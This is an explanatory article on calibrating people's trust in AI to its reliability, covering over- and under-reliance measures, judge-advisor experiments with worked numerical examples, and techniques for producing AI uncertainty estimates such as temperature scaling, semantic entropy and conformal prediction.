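# Uncertainty displays and socio-technical models of trust: matching people's trust in AI to its reliability

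## Trust, reliability and the aim of matching them

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because users seldom know in advance which outputs are right. To help with calibration, researchers and designers have worked on displays that show how uncertain an output is, and on models of how people come to judge a system from its interface, its makers, its other users and the institutions behind it.

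Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment needs a doctor's appointment or can just be monitored, according to AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). If a chatbot tells her a symptom is minor, she can accept the answer or check it, which may mean taking an afternoon off work. Ideally she would check only the wrong answers, but nothing in the text marks them. In a late-2025 poll that AP describes, roughly a quarter of US adults had used an AI tool for health information in the past 30 days. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but people can find an answer helpful without being able to tell whether it is correct.

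### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of this research uses a definition of trust developed for people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will perform an action that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. By this definition, a person's trust in an AI is at issue only if they have something to lose when its answer is wrong.

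Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom people see as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See (2004) applied the concept to machines in their review *Trust in automation*. They argued that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may attribute intentions to it anyway, especially once it has human features such as speech. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. They preferred "attitude" to "willingness" because they thought willingness was close to intention, and intentions also depend on things like workload and self-confidence. Later writers blend the two definitions. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems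 through Education*, credit Lee and See with defining trust as willingness to be vulnerable, which is Mayer and colleagues' definition. The difference matters little, since both definitions keep trust separate from what a person then does.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system, though people also form a view of it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates actual trustworthiness (how well the system meets a person's standards) from perceived trustworthiness (how well the person believes it does). Wilson presumably cares most about reliability, or how often the answers are right. Another user might care just as much about fairness.

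Reliance is observable behaviour, such as Wilson staying at work and booking no appointment. Over-reliance means following an incorrect output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Lee and See give older examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

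People make the same two errors with chatbots, rejecting some good advice and accepting some bad advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports an experiment in which community health workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones in low-ambiguity cases. The workers could tell correct answers from incorrect ones to some degree, but not well enough to be safe.

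Whether users should trust an AI more or less depends on whether its answers are correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that higher trust was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot's answer was correct and lower accuracy when it was incorrect. A general rise in trust would therefore lead people to reject fewer correct answers but accept more incorrect ones. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

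### Why trust and reliance come apart

In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person compares their trust with the perceived risk of the situation and acts only if the trust is greater. This explains how behaviour can change while trust stays the same. For example, someone who trusts a chatbot fairly well on questions about medicines might ask whether to take a vitamin with food and follow the answer. If she then asks whether to double her dose of a blood thinner, she might get an equally fluent answer but phone the pharmacist. She may trust the chatbot just as much in both cases, but she sees more risk in the second because a mistake about the blood thinner could kill her.

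People can also rely on an AI without trusting it. Someone short of time may act on an answer she doubts. Schlicker and colleagues point out that behaviour that looks like trust may come from time pressure or social conformity, and Mayer and colleagues add a lack of alternatives. Some people in the poll that AP describes have few alternatives; about 3 in 10 said one reason they used AI was that they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit. An observer who saw only their choices would overestimate how much they trust AI.

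Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. With a chatbot, using the answer is quick and checking it is slow, so time pressure would probably increase reliance in most cases.

Self-confidence also affects whether people rely on a machine. Those who think highly of their own ability and little of the machine's tend to do the task themselves, and they can misjudge how good they are at it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

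### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See explain appropriate trust with a diagram that plots trust against capability. The two match along the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See call closeness to the diagonal *calibration*.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about common side effects and 55% of questions about drug interactions, and a user asks equal numbers of each. Overall, it is right 75% of the time. If she expects 75% accuracy on every question, her trust matches the system's overall reliability, but she trusts it too little on side effects and too much on interactions.

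Lee and See use two further terms, *resolution* and *specificity*, for what is missing. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the user's trust moved only from 72% to 77% between the two topics, its resolution would be poor, because reliability differs by 40 points. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity). Someone whose trust falls when the chatbot loses its connection to web search, and recovers when the connection returns, has high temporal specificity.

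People can trust one part of a system less than another, at least in some settings. In the industrial simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Those operators had separate controllers to observe, though. A chatbot answers questions about drug interactions and side effects in the same text box and the same tone, so users have fewer cues about how reliable it is on each.

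The diagram does not show how to measure trust. Reliability has a natural scale, the share of correct outputs, but trust is an attitude and has none. The example expresses trust as a percentage by treating it as the success rate a person expects, which is convenient but perhaps too simple.

Lee and See also ask what information trust rests on, and distinguish *performance*, *process* and *purpose*. Performance is what the system does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. (These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person.)

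Wilson is poorly placed to judge any of them. If she stays home with a minor complaint and recovers, she learns little about whether the answer was correct, because most minor complaints pass. She cannot inspect how the model reached its answer. The model's purpose is also broad, since it is a general assistant rather than a diagnostic device. People can still trust a system without this evidence. In one study that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose began with a high level of faith in it, before they had much experience of its performance. Lee and See add that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

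### One system, many answers

The question "Do you trust the chatbot?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a task. Mayer and colleagues insisted that "Do you trust them?" be followed by "trust them to do what?", since ability in one task may not carry over to another. With AI outputs, one also has to ask whether to trust the particular answer.

If a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 answers, a user may know this figure but be unable to tell which answers are right. If she follows every answer, she makes 20 mistakes. If she instead follows 80 answers picked at random to match the figure, she can expect to follow 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones, for a total of 32 mistakes. Her trust matches the system's overall reliability, but this doesn't help her decide which answers to follow, and following only 80% of them at random makes her decisions worse. To do better than accepting everything,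 she needs a signal that varies from answer to answer and correlates with correctness.

Confidence figures are meant to help people judge how far to trust a system's answers. In this context, "calibration" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence figures match its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it marks as 70% certain are correct. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. If users ignore a calibrated model's figures, their trust may still be poorly calibrated. Conversely, an experienced user's trust can be calibrated even when the model is overconfident. If only 70% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are correct, she may have learned to treat those answers as 70% certain.

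### From uncertainty to trust

The uncertainty in such a figure has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the data. Many conditions begin with a headache and tiredness, and no model, however well trained, can tell from those two facts alone which one a patient has. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when the patient takes a drug that was hardly mentioned in the training data. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires more information about the case, such as a blood test. A user who knew which kind she faced would know whether to get the test or consult a better-informed source, but a single percentage does not separate the two.

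Uncertainty displays rest on the theory that people who are shown uncertainty will adjust their trust accordingly. In *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, a survey of research on visual data-analysis tools, Boley and Sun (2022) set out a version of this theory taken from earlier work. Analysts tend to calibrate their trust correctly when they recognise uncertainty and to miscalibrate it when they don't. They may also misplace their trust because they see uncertainty where there is none or mistake its nature. Boley and Sun present this as a position rather than an experimental result, but it is reasonable, and most display designs assume something like it.

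For the theory to work in practice, several things have to go right in succession:

- The estimate must be sound. A high confidence figure on a wrong answer is worse than no figure.
- The display must be legible, so that people take from it what the designers meant.
- People must use it correctly, giving it neither too much weight nor too little.
- The user must be able to act on doubt once she has it.

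If each of these held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about two times in five.

Confidence indicators may not be legible to everyone who uses them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, three of them under 18, about confidence indicators on medical answers. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it for the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their reading during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but it does show that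 not everyone reads a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer is correct.

People may understand an AI's confidence information without using it to check answers. In a survey of 1,000 US users by the same team, most verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but they mainly searched elsewhere or inspected sources, and used confidence information from the AI much less.

Acting on doubt may be hardest in medicine. *What's the Difference?* (2026) observes that lay users of AI-assisted self-diagnosis are not trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another, so they have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation. A "low confidence" label would give Wilson a reason to see a doctor, but she would still need a free afternoon to go.

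### Two families of tool

Uncertainty displays apply to individual outputs. They include percentages, "high" and "low" labels, hedged wording, highlighting of doubtful passages and lists of possible answers, and designers often combine them with links to sources. They could improve what Lee and See call the resolution and specificity of trust, because a display, unlike a system's reputation, can change with each answer. Their effects may be modest. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 participants saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with one of several confidence or source indicators, or with none. The indicators had a small effect on people's perceptions of the chatbot, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical about medical questions whichever indicator they saw. They rated things like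 trust and accuracy, so the experiment does not show what they would have done with the advice.

People have usually formed a view of a system before they read any confidence figure. Socio-technical models therefore treat the system together with the people, organisations and rules around it, and describe how a person infers trustworthiness from the available cues. Schlicker and colleagues note that two people can judge the same system differently because one draws on her own experience with it and the other on a certification label. People also draw on hearsay. Lee and See cite a study in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. Such models mostly explain trust and do not flag wrong answers, but they can guide design. When the health workers in the *Trade-offs* experiment used a version named Health-Dept-Bot,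 they followed 90.5% of its correct advice and only 9.1% of its incorrect advice. The estimated effect on over-reliance is imprecise, with a standard error nearly half its size. The name may also not be the cause, since *Trade-offs* attributes the better match at least partly to an interface that slowed the workers down.

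## How researchers measure whether trust matches reliability

Researchers can observe whether a person follows an AI's advice, but they have to ask about trust or infer it from behaviour. Many experiments therefore count how often people follow the AI's right and wrong answers, as the study of community health workers did, and also ask participants to fill in a trust questionnaire.

### The judge-advisor experiment

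The usual design comes from research on how people take advice from one another, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" makes a suggestion. The participant gives an initial answer to a case, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether the participant's answer got better or worse after the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran an experiment with 200 online participants. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake, both before and after seeing a model's prediction. Half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced the prediction highlighted.

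In a variant of the design, participants see the AI's advice together with the case and answer only once. This is closer to how people use chatbots, since they presumably don't write down their own answer before asking. However, if a participant's answer matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind. Perhaps for this reason, the variant is less common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty collected a first answer and four used the variant (some did both).

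Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have to commit to an answer before they see its advice. If so, the standard experiment, which asks for a first answer, probably underestimates over-reliance in everyday use.

### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is *agreement*, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's advice. *Switching* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers can divide how far a person moved toward the advice by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

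These figures don't depend on whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes cases where the AI made no difference. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied a lot between studies. Clinicians reading MRI scans, for example, tended to stick with their first judgement, which limited what the AI could add.

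To find out whether reliance is appropriate, researchers have to separate right advice from wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) describes the ideal as following recommendations if and only if they are correct. Two error rates measure how far people fall short of it:

- Over-reliance = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

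Schemmer and colleagues objected that these rates still include cases in which the AI merely confirmed what the person already thought. They proposed two measures that cover only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong and switched to right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right
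- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right and resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

In their experiment, participants without the highlighting had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. They resisted wrong advice fairly well but ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. With the highlighting, RAIR was 39% and RSR was 69%. Only the rise in RAIR was statistically significant, and just barely (p = 0.05).

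Researchers need to read the two measures together, because a person who simply follows more advice will have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation.

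Because RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the AI confirms a person's initial judgment, they also leave out some benefits of uncertainty displays. Suppose Wilson thinks a symptom is minor, the chatbot wrongly agrees, and she drops the idea of seeing a doctor. A good uncertainty display might have prevented that mistake, but the improvement would not change either measure.

### A worked example

Suppose users answer 100 yes/no questions with an AI whose advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20. With display A, they follow 72 of the 80 right outputs and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With display B, they follow 60 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. To calculate RAIR and RSR, we also need the answers users gave before seeing the advice. Suppose those were right on 50 of the 80 questions where the AI was right and 15 of the 20 where it was wrong, and that users kept their answer whenever the AI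 agreed with it.

| Measure | Display A | Display B | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86% | 66% | 100% |
| Switches, out of 45 disagreements | 31 | 11 | 45 |
| Right outputs followed | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs followed (over-reliance) | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| RAIR | 22 of 30 (73%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| RSR | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
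| Correct final answers | 78 | 74 | 80 |

B's users are better at telling right advice from wrong. They follow right advice 45 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 20 points for A's users, and their over-reliance is less than half that of A's users. But they get fewer answers correct, and both groups would get more correct if they accepted all the advice.

This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. Compared with always following the AI, a user gains a correct answer each time she rejects a wrong output and loses one each time she rejects a right output. A's users reject 6 wrong outputs and 8 right ones, so they end up with 78 correct answers, 2 fewer than the AI's 80. B's users reject 14 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, so they end up with 74. To beat the AI, a user has to reject more wrong outputs than right ones. Rejecting a larger share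 of the wrong outputs than of the right ones, as both groups do, isn't enough.

Researchers who measured only over-reliance would recommend display B, while those who measured only accuracy would recommend display A. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality.

Which display is better also depends on how harmful each mistake is. If following wrong advice is twice as bad as rejecting right advice, the total harm is 36 units for A's users, 32 for B's users, and 40 for someone who always follows the AI. B is best whenever following wrong advice is more than one and a half times as bad. This is often plausible for health questions, where rejecting a correct "it's nothing serious" may waste an afternoon, while accepting an incorrect one could do much more harm.

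### Doing better together than alone

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Neither display in the example achieves this, which would require more than 80 correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues use complementary performance as their test of appropriate reliance, so any combination of RAIR and RSR that achieves it counts as appropriate.

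The test may be impossible to pass if an AI's errors are random, because nothing about a case then hints at whether the AI is wrong. People should then follow whichever party is right more often. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have a pattern that people can learn. A person may also have little to add if the AI is far better than she is. Fok and Weld ask in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) whether an AI that performs at a superhuman level should operate on its own.

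*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses were typical of decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks where people created something. Combinations also tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The example above is a decision task in which the AI was stronger, so its result is fairly typical.

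The later review by Raees and Papangelis does not pool effects in this way, but it covers attempts to improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis classed the intervention's effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of their 22 studies, negative in five and absent in six. These counts are hard to interpret because the studies didn't all measure the same thing. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten reported RAIR and only eight reported under-reliance. If a study reported over-reliance alone, display B could be classed as a success even though its users rejected 20 right answers.

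### Where the loss comes from

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the case, the participant's first answer and the AI's advice, and she knows how likely each answer is to be right given what she sees. She then has to choose one of the two answers. Guo and colleagues calculate three scores for her:

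- The *baseline* is her score if she must pick either the person or the AI in advance and stick with that choice.
- The *benchmark* is her score if she can choose case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is her best possible score if she must side with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the participant did.

The gap between the benchmark and a participant's lower score has two parts. *Reliance loss*, the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. *Discrimination loss*, the mis-reliant benchmark minus the participant's score, comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments with different scales.

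In the worked example, the baseline is 80, the higher of the AI's score alone (80) and the users' score alone (65). If the material always contains enough information to show who is right when the user and the AI disagree, the benchmark is 95, because the two agree on a wrong answer in the other five cases.

A's users sided with the AI in 31 of 45 disagreements. If the rational decision-maker sided with the AI equally often, it would accept all 30 right outputs and one wrong one, for a score of 94. A's users scored 78. They lost 1 point through over-reliance and 16 through poor discrimination, so they need help telling right outputs from wrong ones. B's users sided with the AI only 11 times, for which the best possible score is 76. They scored 74, losing 19 points through under-reliance and only 2 through poor discrimination, so they mostly need to follow the AI more often.

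Suppose instead that nothing in the material indicates who is right. The AI is right in 30 of the 45 disagreements, so the rational decision-maker sides with it every time and scores 80. By this standard, A's users *under*-rely on the AI, even though they accepted 70% of its wrong outputs, which the usual definition counts as heavy over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published research. Teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers often attribute the losses to people accepting wrong recommendations.

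Researchers disagree partly about whether to judge reliance by its outcome or by what a person could have known. According to Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld favour the latter. On that view, someone who follows an answer with a 95% chance of being right has relied on it appropriately even if it turns out to be wrong. This seems right as a standard for users, but outcomes are still useful for evaluating a display, since users can only act on the information it gives them.

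Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was consistently better than they were. Even the rational decision-maker gained very little from seeing the participants' answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either people or the AI alone, but only by a small part of what was possible. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did rely on the AI more than was optimal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases.

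The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw it straight away. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall level of reliance closer to the right one without helping them tell good advice from bad.

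The benchmark is hard to estimate, however, because if every case is a different text, researchers have only one outcome for each. They can treat the outcomes in their data as known, which overestimates how well the rational decision-maker can do, or group similar cases, which underestimates it. Guo and colleagues used the first method and confirmed their conclusions with the second. Their framework also assumes a choice between two answers, which doesn't fit a user who takes a chatbot's draft and rewrites half of it.

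### Questionnaires and behaviour

Questionnaires are a much easier way to measure trust. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants after the task to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. Participants with the highlighting reported no more trust, even though they accepted more of the advice that corrected them.

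*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, which makes them a weak substitute for observing behaviour.

Behavioural scores can also mislead if they combine responses to right and wrong advice in one number. When most advice is right, a combined score can rise just because people follow more advice overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence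 that people got better at telling the two apart.

### Half-wrong advice and small stakes

The model in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the cases so that each participant saw eight correct predictions and eight wrong ones. A natural sample of 16 reviews would include only about two errors, too few to measure how a participant responds to them.

But the proportion of errors can determine which display looks better. If the users in the worked example saw 50 right and 50 wrong outputs and followed each type as often as before, A's users would get 60 answers correct and B's users 72.5, compared with 50 for always following the AI. This reverses the ranking, because with these rates of following, B is better only if the AI is right less than about 73% of the time. Real users might also become more sceptical of an AI that was so often wrong. Researchers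 should recalculate results from experiments with advice that is wrong half the time to reflect the error rate people will actually meet, which is possible if a study reports separate rates of following right and wrong advice.

Participants in these experiments also have little to lose, although trust requires vulnerability by Mayer and colleagues' definition. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so a perfect score earned less than two euros more than getting everything wrong. People with more at stake might check more carefully, or they might be frightened into accepting whatever the AI recommends.

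In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The results may carry over reasonably well to lay users of a health chatbot, but less well to a radiologist who uses the same system every day. Raees and Papangelis add that most of the measures assume a task with a fixed right answer and a choice to accept or reject the AI's output. Many requests to generative AI have no fixed right answer and don't involve a simple choice to accept or reject.

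### How much trust is enough?

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to put a number on the right amount of trust. Participants watched short videos about police facial recognition (711 people) or biometric payments (227 people) and filled in a nine-item questionnaire about the technology's competence, benevolence and risks, and the legal and other safeguards around it. They also picked one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers matched scores to descriptions to derive ranges for interpreting the scores. They suggest aiming for moderate to high trust and treating complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust.

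The ranges may help designers notice extreme attitudes before people start using a system, as Beltrão and colleagues intend. Designers can't use them to tell whether trust is calibrated, because the calculation leaves out the system's reliability. For example, moderate trust would be too high for a system that is wrong half the time and too low for one that is almost never wrong.

Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, and measured calibration as the gap between the ratings and the system's performance. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but barely distinguished between the three. This overlap makes it more reasonable to compare trust ratings with accuracy, but suggests the ratings capture an estimate of quality rather than a willingness to be vulnerable.

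Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use reliance instead of ratings as a proxy for trust. Their "trust calibration distance" is the total reward the best possible decisions would have earned minus the reward a team actually earned. In the worked example, with one point per correct answer, the distance is 22 for display A, 26 for display B and 20 for a user who accepts every output. By this measure, that user would count as the best calibrated of the three, although she doesn't try to tell right answers from wrong ones.

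## Where an AI system's uncertainty estimate comes from

Developers can produce a displayed confidence figure in several ways, which may give different results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a language model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse. An "80% confident" label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developers got the 80%.

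### Class probabilities and temperature scaling

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, such as "melanoma", "mole" and "other" for a photograph of a skin lesion. It computes a raw score z for each option, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. If the scores are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. These measure how high the model scores each option relative to the others, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers given a probability of 84% are right 84% of the time. A large network can keep raising its probabilities on the training examples after its accuracy on new cases has stopped improving, which makes it overconfident.

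Temperature scaling is a common correction. Developers use labelled cases that the model did not train on to find the value of T at which the probabilities best fit the outcomes. If that value is 2, the probabilities above become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model makes the same choices with less confidence.

Temperature scaling adjusts every case with a single number, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident about rare lesions and underconfident about common ones. Some researchers build the correction into training instead. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) combines a training objective that reduces overconfidence with one that preserves the model's ability to tell cases apart.

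### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so long answers get low probabilities. For example, an answer of twenty tokens at 95% each has a probability of 36%. To adjust for length, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 95% in this example.

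Developers can also score the uncertainty of single words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) defined a word's uncertainty as 1 − exp(m), where m is the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% has an uncertainty of 29%.

These figures measure how likely the model was to write those words, which depends on phrasing as well as fact. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that could use any of the three may give each a low probability, even though the fact isn't in doubt. Wrong words can also get a high probability. Once a model has written the first half of the wrong drug's name, for example, the second half is almost certain to follow.

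### Confidence in the model's own words

Companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, but anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow each multiple-choice answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. They told the models that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Villavicencio and colleagues also had a model break its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a separate figure for each.

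The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the answer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the number depends both on whether the model has some internal signal of its own uncertainty and on whether it expresses that signal accurately. It also varies with the wording of the prompt. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" are a less precise form of the same estimate and have the same weaknesses.

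### Agreement among repeated answers

Developers can also put the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* is a version of this that ignores differences in wording. It first groups the answers by meaning, often with the help of another model, and then measures how spread out they are across the groups:

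semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) × log p(m)

In the simplest version, p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If all ten answers tell Wilson to wait, the entropy is 0. If seven tell her to wait and three tell her to see a doctor, the entropy is 0.61 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.69 for two meanings.

Semantic entropy measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is right. A model that has thoroughly learned a false claim may repeat it every time and score 0. A question with several good answers can produce high entropy even if every answer the model gives is correct.

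Models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, so asking several of them does not solve the first problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions about financial documents to six companies' models. The average correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was 0.43, or 0.21 under a provisional rescoring. If their errors were independent, it would be about zero.

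Repeated answers from one model also can't separate chance in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In principle, comparing several models trained on the same task can. Suppose the models give two diagnoses an average probability of 50% each. If every model gives each diagnosis 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models give 100% to one diagnosis and half give 100% to the other, it is epistemic, because the models disagree about something that more data could settle. But a deployed chatbot is usually a single model, and as Lin and colleagues explain, this method then counts all its uncertainty as aleatoric, even where the model lacks knowledge.

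### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, a common version works like this:

1. Developers set aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, they compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right answer.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at rank (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
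4. For each new case, the system lists every answer whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

The length of the list indicates how uncertain the model is. For a lesion with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the list contains only the most likely option, while for one with 50%, 30% and 20%, it contains all three.

The list is guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. This is because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, though a worse model generally produces longer lists.

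But the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose the list contains the right answer for 98% of patients with common conditions and 58% of patients with rare ones. If 80% of patients have common conditions, overall coverage is the promised 90%, even though the list misses the right answer for 42% of patients with rare conditions. The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases stop resembling the old ones, for example when a hospital starts using a different camera. And it is hard to apply to free text, where there is no fixed list of possible answers.

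### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

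ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

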